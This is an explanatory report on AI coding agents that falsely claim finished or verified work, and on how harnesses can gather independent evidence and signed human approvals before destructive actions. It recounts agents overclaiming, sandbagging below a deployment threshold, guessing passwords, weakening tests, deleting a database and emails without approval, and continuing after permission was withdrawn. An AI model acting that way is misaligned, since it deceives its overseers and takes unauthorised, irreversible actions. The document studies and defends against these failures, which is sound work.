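The companies that build the models now track the problem too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models, the safety reports published with a release, include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Other comparisons by the two companies are broader. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the later GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol, another of its models. Misaligned behaviour covers much more than false reports, so this improvement doesn't necessarily extend to them.

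Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false. This differs from the failure in OverclaimBench, where no one asked for a false statement.

### Evidence that agents see but don't act on

An agent may also have the relevant facts and still end the task badly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, call this the evidence-action gap. They introduced faults into 102 solvable code-repair tasks, such as a source folder that the agent could read but not change. Eight models produced 19,371 runs of at most 80 steps each. For most of the faults, fixed rules defined what an agent must have seen to understand its situation. With the locked folder, the agent must have had an edit refused and either seen proof that another account owned the folder or been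 refused when it tried to change the folder's permissions.

Six of the faults needed outside help. Agents saw sufficient evidence of them in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and a third of the runs continued until they ran out of steps. In 3.8% of the runs, the agent tried something unsafe, such as guessing passwords, after it had the evidence.

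Giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that used up all their steps to below 7%. It also led to ten needless handovers over a temporary fault that cleared after two failed calls. One small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. In a separate experiment, it handed over in 42.5% of the runs with lasting faults when the harness reminded it of the evidence it had collected, up from 16.3%.

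The handover messages described the obstacle much more completely than they described the agent's own work. A model judge rated 3,149 messages and found that 99.7% fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had finished and verified. An owner who has to approve a deletion would need both pieces of information.

To finish a task in this experiment, an agent filled in a field called `verified` to state whether the tests passed. The five fields in the table-deletion gate contain the same kind of assertion. When the fault made the existing tests unreadable, only 12.1% of the runs without the handover tool ended with the field set to "false". Not all the other runs involved a dishonest report, because some ran out of steps and an agent could write its own tests.

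In runs without temporary faults, agents set the field to "true" 5,674 times. Chen and colleagues could settle only 54 of these claims, of which the record supported 37 and contradicted 17. The share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%. The study provides good evidence that agents persist after they have seen enough to stop, but almost none about how often their "true" claims are wrong.

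### From finished work to safety preconditions

Agents evidently make false reports even without pressure to lie, since OverclaimBench applied none. A transcript isn't enough to establish whether the agents meant to mislead. In the real sessions, the cause of about half of the false reports was impossible to determine.

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both about training, though they tested neither. One is that graders rewarded convincing summaries because they couldn't tell whether the work had been done. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. The other is that the training tasks were easy enough for the model always to do the work it reported, so it never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and saying it was finished. That difference appeared only when the work became long and tedious. On either account, a model could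 overclaim without planning to deceive.

None of these studies measured how often an agent falsely reports that a backup exists or that an owner approved. The rate could be much lower than in OverclaimBench. An agent can check for a backup with one query, but it has to read a great deal to make an honest claim about 240 proofs. Smyth and colleagues made their tasks large partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. But an agent that truthfully enters "false" at a gate can't continue its task, whereas one that admits to a partial review can still submit its brief. If training has taught agents to finish tasks, this is a reason to expect more false answers at gates.

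The rate probably also differs between the five preconditions for deleting a table. "Nothing still reads the table" is the most like a file review. An agent that takes it literally has to search every program that might use the table, and it could easily search 40 out of 100, find nothing and report that nothing reads it. By contrast, the owner's approval is usually a single record. Applying the 52.8% to every field would therefore be a mistake, and the weight a claim deserves also depends on more than one error rate.

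### Training agents to report honestly

If training causes false reports, better training might prevent them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the most developed attempt at this. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists every instruction and constraint its answer should have met, including implicit ones, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it.

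Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the method relies on honesty being the easier way to earn the reward. Nobody needs to know whether the model really cheated. In their example, a genuine solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training on the answer favours the trick. Suppose that a false denial in the confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. The model still does better to admit the trick if the judge accepts an honest admission more than half of the time, which seems likely because the model can point to the trick.

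OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge became worse at spotting bad answers during training. The same judge also scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

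OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on several sets of tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. The average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. The share of failures it concealed depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in half of the tests, it would have concealed about 9% of its failures, and if it did so in a fifth of them, it would have concealed 22%. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

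Confessions failed mostly because the model was confused about its instructions or hadn't realised it had made a mistake. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues reported that a newer round of training had made the model more likely overall to admit bad behaviour when it had occurred, but results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In this test, the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit. A gate where the agent must say whether it considered less destructive options depends on the agent reporting the reason for its action, which was missing from these confessions.

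Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and leave out what nobody thought to ask about. Similarly, an agent may report truthfully on every precondition a gate lists and leave out a problem the list doesn't cover. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, found that a related method, training the agent to call a reporting tool at the moment it covertly misbehaves, cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%.

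Earlier honesty training has not stopped agents from misleading readers in the reports they write as a normal part of a task. After the trouble with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came later and still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, with an explicit false claim in 48.4%. This isn't evidence against confessions, because the researchers judged only the ordinary reports and deliberately did not question the agents afterwards, when the same models might have admitted the gaps.

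A gate could require a confession before the action instead of after it. Confessions cover uncertainties and judgement calls, so an agent can report its guesses there. The PocketOS agent said after deleting the database that it had guessed. If it knew at the time that it was guessing, requiring a confession first might have prevented the deletion. But an agent that is certain that a database with "test" in its name is a test copy would have no uncertainty to report.

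## Evidence the harness collects for itself

When the harness can check a precondition itself, the gate no longer depends on the agent being honest. Suppose the agent has to remove the code that reads the table, and merge this change into the project's main version, before deleting the table. The gate for merging requires that the tests pass, and the agent reports that they did. It may not have run them. *Nidus* (2026) describes an agent that submitted evidence with the status "passed", and "governance-audit" as the witness, for features it had never tested.

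If the harness runs the tests itself, the result is independent evidence. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) calls this "hard" evidence.

### Replacing "tests passed"

The harness can replace the agent's report in six steps, each of which prevents a different failure.

1. The harness asks the code repository for the hash of the version that the agent wants to merge. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of some contents, and in practice any change to the contents gives a different hash. The agent therefore can't test one version and merge another.
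2. It copies that version into a fresh environment that the agent can't write to. This keeps out anything in the agent's own workspace that makes the tests pass only there, such as an edited library.
3. It takes the test files and their settings from a protected copy, so an agent that has deleted or weakened a failing test gains nothing.
4. It runs the tests and reads the result from the test program, including how many tests ran. This rules out a false report, and also a "pass" in which no test ran at all.
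5. It stores the result together with the hash, in a place where the agent can't write. The agent can't forge a result or borrow one from another version.
6. Immediately before merging, it compares the stored hash with the hash of what it is about to merge, and refuses if they differ. This stops edits made after the tests.

Tying a result to one exact version is called binding. The refund example, where the agent had looked up a different charge for the same amount, lacked binding.

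*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls a check independent only if it is separate from the agent, doesn't read the agent's account of its work, and runs code that the agent can't change. Many projects already have a validation step, but it often sits in the same repository as the work. Such a step is separate from the agent, but the agent can edit it, and it often receives the agent's summary as input. Some harnesses have no check at all. Bhardwaj and colleagues quote the documentation of a harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026, which describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

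Small configuration details can also make a good check ineffective. On GitHub, a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) therefore advises that a check should fail if it finds no evidence.

### The gap between check and action

Evidence about the backup can go out of date before the agent acts. Suppose a test restore succeeds at 3:00, and the backup service confirms this to the harness at 9:00. While the agent prepares the deletion, a clean-up job removes the backup at 9:04 to save space, and the agent deletes the table at 9:05. The evidence was accurate at 9:00, but by 9:05 it was no longer fresh, meaning that it no longer described the present state.

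Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem and have known it from operating systems for decades. In the classic case, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomicity for Agents*, a program checks that it may open a file, but an attacker makes the file name point to a different file before the program opens it. The gap between check and use is longer for agents because a language model takes seconds or more to choose its next step. The agent can also cause the change itself. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a backup during a database migration before it had finished transferring the data.

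Research on this problem in agents is recent, and a July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on it. In the first, *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong wrote 66 test tasks and tried three remedies together: rewriting the prompts, monitoring for changes, and fusing a check and its action into a single tool. The share of runs with such a flaw fell only from 12% to 8%. The second, the study by Jiang and colleagues, found the problem to be widespread in ten open-source agents that use web browsers. Their remedy checks the page again just before each click, which shortens the gap from seconds to around a tenth of a second but can't close it, because an outside program has no way to freeze a web page.

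The harness could likewise query the backup service again just before the deletion, or refuse any confirmation more than five seconds old. An expiry limit is easy to add, but a backup can still disappear within five seconds. A test result needs less protection because the version a hash identifies can't change, though the libraries and services it uses can.

Closing the gap between the check and the action requires an atomic operation, which does both in a single uninterruptible step. This is feasible when the system that carries out the action also holds the facts being checked. For example, a database can lock a table's permissions, confirm that no program has permission to read the table, delete it and release the lock. But that lock can't keep a backup on another service from being deleted.

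Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, has a solution for facts that live in another system. The other service issues a reservation, which is a signed permission for one exact action on one exact version of the target. It expires after a set time and works only once. The system that carries out the action uses up the reservation in the same atomic step as the action itself. If the reservation lasts for a time $\tau$ and each system's clock is within $\epsilon$ of a common time, the action can happen at most

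$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the service issued it. With a lifetime of 60 seconds and clocks accurate to one second, this is 62 seconds. The facts may still change during that period, since a reservation stays valid even if the service withdraws the permission behind it. For the backup, then, the service would also have to promise not to delete it before the reservation expires.

Pieces of fresh evidence may concern different cases. The gate requires a recent backup that can be restored. Suppose the harness finds a record of a backup from last night and a record of a successful test restore this morning, but the test used last week's backup. Both records are genuine and current, but nobody has ever restored last night's backup. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling and prevents it by requiring every piece of evidence to identify the same case. In this example, both records would have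 to carry the same backup identifier.

Telling the agent to watch for changes is simpler but works poorly. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks with the rule that they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another relevant fact. Without any signal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task through an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. In many of these runs the agent could not have found out. But in the 14 where its ordinary tools would have revealed what had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. A timely notice cut the totals to 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0 for Sonnet 5.5. When the agents instead had a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol used it nearly every time and made 2 unauthorised changes, while Sonnet 5.5 mostly didn't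 use it and made 22.

### Missing answers and altered records

A check may return no result, for example because the backup service has timed out. The gate should then block the action, because otherwise an outage would be enough to open it. But a missing result needs a different follow-up from a result showing that the precondition is unmet.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give each check three possible results: pass, reject and unable to tell. A check may return "unable to tell" only if the harness called it incorrectly or if its own files are missing or unreadable. If the agent's work is missing, empty or malformed, the check must reject it. By the same logic, a check that finds an empty list of backups should reject, so the agent can go and make one. After a timeout, the harness should try again and then call a person, rather than send the agent to fix a backup that may be fine.

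The harness can also lose track of whether an action has happened. In an experiment in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), researchers killed a process partway through its work and let it recover. All 60 trials returned success, although in some the action had taken effect more than once. If the connection drops during the table deletion, a harness that resends the request might delete a new table that somebody has since created under the same name. It should first check whether the original table is gone.

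The stored results must stay as the harness wrote them. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. In the log that Bhardwaj and colleagues use, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can still recompute all the hashes, so it helps to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

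*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) also describes a hash-chained log, but the published verification procedure only compares each line with its own hash. An agent with write access could change a line and its hash together, or remove the line, without being detected by the procedure. Even this much protection seems unusual. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works related to recording what agents do and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering.

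An entry can be preserved unaltered and still be false. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that signing a record doesn't establish that its content is true.

### Gates on the stages of a job

By November 2026, several groups had built systems that require current evidence at the moment of action, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists six such proposals. One of them, *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, July 2026), has been tested on a fairly large scale. It moves a code change to the next stage, such as "reviewed", "tested" or "ready to merge", only on evidence that is fresh, bound to the current source code and checkable by a program. The agent's statement that the change is ready isn't enough. "Proof" here means evidence that the gate accepts under stated assumptions about what to trust, not a proof that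 the code is correct.

The main experiment is an ablation, which compares versions of a system with different parts removed, across 9,240 individual trials, or cells. Huang and colleagues counted hidden failures, in which the code passes the tests the agent can see but fails others it can't. The table gives results for trials with an injected fault.

| How the system controlled the agent | Hidden failures in 1,800 trials | Share |
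|---|---|---|
| Simple loop with a computing budget | 31 | 1.7% |
| Reviewer added, but the review doesn't act as a gate | 14 | 0.8% |
| Review enforced as a gate | 2 | 0.1% |

Huang and colleagues preregistered the comparison between the simple loop and the full gate. The difference is 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5). They stress the drop from 14 to 2, which came with similar compute, as a sign that enforcing the review matters more than having a reviewer. The counts don't quite support this, since the drop from 31 to 14 is larger, but enforcement does appear to remove most of the remaining 14.

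The evidence is limited because the experiment used one family of models and 24 tasks, and hidden failures were rare to begin with. If the trials were spread evenly, each task had about 75 of the 1,800, so one or two unusual tasks could explain the whole difference between 14 and 2.

In separate tests, the system never marked unfinished work as done in any of ten scenarios, and it rejected all 18 kinds of tampering the researchers tried on its signed receipts. The signing keys were local. Writing about a similar arrangement, Madatha warns that any process running under the same user account can read the key and forge a valid stamp, and agents often run under that account.

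Madatha's control plane, published in June 2026, shows what the rules of such a system can look like. It divides the development of a feature into phases, and ordinary code enforces these guards:

- A phase can't start until the previous one has ended.
- A phase that never started can't end.
- A phase can't end without the required receipts for work that the main agent had to delegate to specialist agents.
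- For critical work, the specification phase can't end without a recorded review of the specification.
- If other agents wrote files during a phase, it can't end until a security scan of the changes comes back clean.

The system also calls a person after three failed attempts at an automatic fix. The agent cannot persuade the system to waive these rules, because no language model applies them. But some of them still depend indirectly on the agent's own claims. The agent itself calls the tool that records a delegation, so a guard that checks for the receipt may only confirm that the agent made the call.

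Madatha acknowledges a similar weakness in how the system links files to requirements. The agent declares which files it changed for which requirement, which Madatha calls an honour system. In this case, though, the harness can compare the declaration with a list of the files that actually changed. It flags any that the agent left out, but only after the edit.

The control plane caught all 45 violations that Madatha planted, such as altered files and forbidden commands. As Madatha says, this shows only that the detectors work on the kinds of violation they were written to catch. No one has yet measured how the system affects real projects.

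### What strict gates cost

A gate that refuses every request is safe but useless. *LoopSkill*, a November 2026 study by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, gives the most worrying figures on this risk. In their system, only one program, the gateway, can change a job's official status. Each request must name the current version of that status, the task, and the hashes of the code change and the report. If any of these no longer matches, the gateway rejects the request. This is the atomic check described above, which programmers call compare-and-set, applied to a job's status.

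The researchers compared three set-ups on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and allowed 30 minutes for each attempt. They judged the resulting code with hidden tests, whether or not the gateway had accepted it.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Jobs that passed every gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | no gates |
| Agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 | no gates |
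| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

No job finished, not even the seven with correct code. In eight cases, the agent's report or description of its changes didn't meet the gateway's exact requirements. Six jobs failed while setting up the task and its identifiers, three got stuck recovering a lost message, and two broke the procedure's rules. Much of the trouble came from making a language model copy long identifiers and choose among similar hashes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the software should fill in such values itself. This would also be safer, since a hash that the agent supplies is an assertion until something checks it.

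The study doesn't establish how much strict gates lower success rates in general. Zhao and colleagues cut the planned 140 runs to 60 after seeing interim results, so they call it exploratory. Adding only a reviewer also seemed to lower the success rate, which suggests that the time limit explains part of the drop. The researchers didn't measure how many bad requests the gateway would have stopped, so the drop can't be weighed against the benefit.

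Other gates have interfered much less with agents' work. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* tested a rule that blocked changes until a verification step had been logged, and task completion stayed about the same. Santos-Grueiro's gate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took around 50 milliseconds, and it refused none of the legitimate changes in the study of five models. It also left agents room to continue. In coding tasks where the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production, three of the models published to an approved staging area instead in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed. In both systems, the agent had little or no documentation to get right.

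### When true evidence isn't enough

The main objection to this approach is that an action can still be wrong even when the harness collects evidence that is genuine, fresh and bound to the right version. *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026) quotes a 1970 remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. If no test covers the code that reads the old table, the tests will pass whether or not the agent has removed that code correctly.

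The problem is worse if the agent wrote the tests. If it misunderstood the task, its tests will contain the same misunderstanding as its code. It can also write tests that are easy to pass in order to finish. A clean environment and a protected log don't help, since the harness will accurately record that the weak tests passed.

Checks written by people have similar gaps. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for checks that pass when the thing they should examine is missing, so that an agent could delete its work and be declared finished. They found 47 in their own collection, in code that had passed review and been released. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations that resembled those in its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from an unfamiliar series of law reports.

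Retries add to the risk. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of faulty versions and the agent submits ten faulty versions, the probability that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, assuming the outcomes are independent. This is a good reason to limit the number of attempts, as Madatha does.

The largest body of evidence on this comes from business tasks in which an agent must leave the right records in a database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a test environment developed by researchers at Microsoft and several universities. An agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses tools to change bookings, issue refunds or update insurance claims. Each model attempts each of the 507 tasks 20 times, and after each attempt the harness compares the database with the correct final state. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study,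 succeeded in 66.5% of its trials.

Li and colleagues then asked how many failures would have looked like successes to a simpler check. Of 121,680 trials across twelve models, 79,853 failed. In 80.9% of the failures, the agent had made at least one call that changes data and had ended the conversation cleanly. In 67.2%, the last tool response also contained no explicit errors. Since only 41,827 trials succeeded, failures made up at least 56% of the trials that met all three conditions. The share would probably be lower for the best models alone.

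But in the databases, 77.6% of the failed trials had a wrong value in some field, 43.3% had unwanted changes, and 25.4% lacked a required change. In examples from *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), agents chose the right tool but filled in the wrong status or person, and some created a new record when an update failed. One agent said it had reassigned a task although the field in the database hadn't changed.

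A harness could check the whole session record, which would be better than looking only at the last response and would not require a full check of the database. Averaged across models, about 80% of ThinkingBox failures involved an error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered, and these are visible in the record. But about 10% were successful calls that produced the wrong result, which no error message would reveal.

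### Hidden tests and checks of the final state

Hidden tests solve part of the problem because an agent can't write them, weaken them or tailor its code to them. Zhao and colleagues' procedure for judging code is a good model for a gate. After the agent's write access ended, a separate process saved the exact code change, restored the official test files, added private tests and ran everything once without a network connection. It never sent the results back to the agent. A working gate, however, has to give the agent some feedback when it refuses a change. Each refusal reveals a little about the tests, so they become less hidden over many attempts.

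Hidden tests can still miss defects. Developers can estimate how often by mutation testing, in which they deliberately introduce faults and count how many the tests catch. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) combines mutation testing with hidden tests for AI agents. For the first version of each specification, the tests caught between 86% and 100% of the faulty variants. One variant they missed was an agent that made up numbers.

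A good score may only mean that the checks catch the faults somebody thought of. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work got through. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the checks, 23.3% got through.

A harness can check the final state rather than the steps the agent took, including whether the agent changed records it should have left alone. ThinkingBox can do this because the researchers specified one correct final state for each task in advance and left out tasks with several defensible outcomes. Real work seldom has a correct final state specified in advance. The check also reveals little about the agent's honesty, because in 477 of the 507 tasks an agent could change the database correctly, tell the customer something false and still pass.

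Checking the final state after the table is deleted would be too late, so the harness can instead run the deletion on a restored copy of the database and inspect the result. Even without a complete answer key, it can check that exactly one table is gone, that every other table has the same number of rows as before, and that the programs that use the database still pass their tests against the copy.

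Restoring the copy also tests the backup more thoroughly than checking for a "restore succeeded" record. A backup program that lacks permission to read a table might save its structure without its rows, and the restore could still finish without error. The harness can catch this by comparing the restored table's row count with the live table's. To catch damaged rows, it would have to compare their contents too.

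## Evidence that a person approved the action

Rehearsing the deletion on a copy can show that it removes exactly one table, but not that the table's owner agrees to it. The claim "the owner approved this deletion" combines several conditions: someone with the authority to approve the request confirmed it, the confirmation covered this exact deletion, it hasn't expired, and that person hasn't withdrawn it. An agent that enters "true" in the approval field asserts all of these conditions, and if any is false, the deletion is unauthorised.

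Suppose Maria owns the database. On Monday she writes in the team chat, "Yes, clear out the old tables once the migration is done." On Wednesday she adds, "Let's hold off on anything to do with billing." On Thursday the agent asks to delete `customers_old`. Maria's messages are genuine and she has the authority to approve the deletion, but it isn't clear that she did.

| Part of the approval | What the harness can record | What needs interpretation |
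|---|---|---|
| Who approved | The account that confirmed, and how the person logged in | Whether somebody else was using the account |
| With what authority | The owner listed for this database | Whether she may decide alone if another team's data are in the table |
| Which action | A hash of the exact request | Whether `customers_old` is one of "the old tables" |
| For how long | The time of approval and an expiry time | Whether the migration counts as done |
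| Whether she withdrew it | The approval's current status | Whether customer records are "to do with billing" |

The harness can fill the middle column only if Maria approves through a system that records that information. If she approves in conversation, someone, usually the agent, has to interpret her words.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Agents often interpret their instructions too broadly. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the unauthorised action is to post a reply from the user's account. The test environment didn't block these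 actions, but the agent could always complete the task without them.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one of the unauthorised actions in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). The rate was also about the same, at 19.1%, in runs in which the agent completed the task.

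Several pressures in these tasks each affect one part of an approval. An old instruction may seem to apply after it has expired, or a standing setting may conflict with what the user has just said. Someone without authority may describe the action as reasonable, or an attacker may plant a forged approval. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious text did (23.5% against 17.6%), so a gate that only guards against forged approvals would miss much of the overstepping.

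The researchers built the tasks around situations that tempt agents to overstep, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so agents may have exceeded their authority in other ways. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authorisation in 97. The study didn't ask agents to state at a gate whether they had approval. An agent that had misread its instructions would probably believe it had approval and say so.

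Agents could also contact a simulated user, and did so before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking helps, since an agent that asks may simply be more careful in that run. The simulated user was also unusually reliable, since it always replied and was instructed to refuse every unauthorised action the agent proposed. Agents that contacted it still sometimes overstepped, so the harness can't treat consulting someone as approval for whatever the agent does next.

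### An approval that bypasses the agent

An instruction to wait for approval can fail if only the agent receives it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It started deleting emails anyway. The instruction seems to have dropped out of the model's working memory as it processed her very large inbox. She told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer. A harness that withheld permission to delete until it received her approval would not have depended on the model's memory, and a stop button connected to the harness would have worked from her phone.

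For the table deletion, the harness can obtain Maria's approval without involving the agent. At 14:00 the agent submits its request. The harness freezes it and adds the database's internal identifier for the table, since another table may have the same name. Then it puts the request into a standard format and computes its hash. Without a standard format, the same data with its fields in a different order would give a different hash. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a specification for purchases by agents, also requires this formatting.

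The harness looks up the owner itself, because an agent that could choose the approver might choose someone without authority. It then sends the request to an app on Maria's phone. This is a separate channel, which the agent can neither read nor write to. If the approval button were on a web page, an agent that controlled Maria's browser could press it for her. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the approval service signs a record that contains:

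- Maria's account and the role that gives her authority over this database
- the hash of the request
- the time of approval (14:05) and an expiry time (14:20)
- a serial number, so that the record works only once

Just before the deletion, the gate checks that the request's hash still matches the record, the signature is valid, and the record has not expired or been used. The agent can deliver the record because any alteration would invalidate the signature. The trusted base now includes the approval service, its signing key and Maria's phone.

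The gate must also check with the approval service whether Maria has withdrawn her approval. If she changes her mind at 14:10, the signature is still valid and the record doesn't expire for another ten minutes. The agent can't be relied on to notice the withdrawal. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, agents carried on after an owner had silently withdrawn permission.

If the agent wants to delete 40 tables, this procedure requires Maria to approve each one separately, and people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. She could instead approve the whole list at once, with one hash for all 40 identifiers. Or she could approve a rule, such as "tables in this test database that no program has had permission to read for 100 days". The gate would then have to check each table against the rule, so the harness must be able to check every condition in it.

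### When the agent writes the summary

The hash ties the approval to a specific request, but Maria decides based on what her phone shows. Suppose it shows a sentence written by the agent, "Remove an unused test table (backup confirmed)", while the hash belongs to a request to delete a production table. She approves, and every check at the gate passes. The record is good evidence that Maria pressed the button, but her understanding of the request came from the agent.

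A summary can mislead without being false. It might leave out that a quarterly report uses the table being deleted, or combine the deletion with something harmless, as in "I'll compress the logs and clear the old customer table." To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues instructed their simulated user to split each message into its parts and explicitly refuse the unauthorised ones, but a busy person might just answer "OK". The researchers acknowledge that an agent's framing may influence real people, who may also tire of confirming things.

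The harness can use ordinary code to turn the frozen request into the text Maria reads, instead of relying on the agent's summary. It can add facts it has collected itself, such as whether this is the production database, how many rows the table has and when a test restore last succeeded. If the app also shows Maria the agent's explanation, it should label that explanation as the agent's.

Showing Maria the exact action isn't always enough. If the agent wants to run a 300-line script, the hash ties her approval to text she probably hasn't understood. She would learn more from the result of a rehearsal ("removes 1 table with 48,210 rows and changes nothing else"). The record should then contain the script's hash rather than its file name, because the agent could change the file after she approves.

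### Signed mandates for purchases

Payment companies have developed this kind of approval furthest, because they need to know who authorised a purchase if someone later disputes it. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money.

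Say that a user wants an agent to buy a pair of running shoes for $90, and is there to confirm the purchase. It would go as follows:

1. The agent finds the shoes, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each is bound to this checkout by its hash.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the user's wallet app, displays the purchase, and the user signs both mandates.
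4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which controls access to the user's card. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment credential.
5. The agent gives the merchant this credential and the checkout mandate. The merchant verifies the signature and compares the hash in the mandate with the hash of the checkout it issued. If the user signed for one pair and the agent now presents a checkout for three, the hashes don't match and the merchant refuses.
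6. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor each issue a signed receipt, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so deterministic code must do all the checking, and no language model may operate the trusted surface. The merchant also signs the items and price, which limits what the agent can misrepresent. The payment companies can match a payment to a checkout without seeing what the user bought. AP2 requires signatures with a random component so that nobody can work out the contents by hashing likely shopping baskets until one matches.

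If the user won't be there to confirm, she signs an "open" mandate in advance. It sets constraints, such as running shoes in her size for at most $100, and names the public key of the agent that may use it. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. When the agent finds a suitable pair, it signs a "closed" mandate for that checkout with its own key. The merchant receives both mandates and checks the purchase against each constraint.

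The agent also drafts the constraints, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. If the user wanted trail shoes and the agent wrote "running shoes", she can catch the mistake on the trusted surface before she signs. If she signs without noticing it, the merchant's checks will pass for the wrong kind of shoe.

Another rule is meant to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A dishonest agent could ignore this and go to two merchants, neither of which would know about the other. The credential provider could better enforce the rule by keeping a list of the mandates it has accepted.

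Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, a draft specification developed with Google, has a similar purpose. It uses layers of signed credentials to show that an agent stayed within the limits a person had set. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that when the buyer is absent, the merchant gets enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. Google and Mastercard have contributed the two specifications to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, describes a need for a common foundation.

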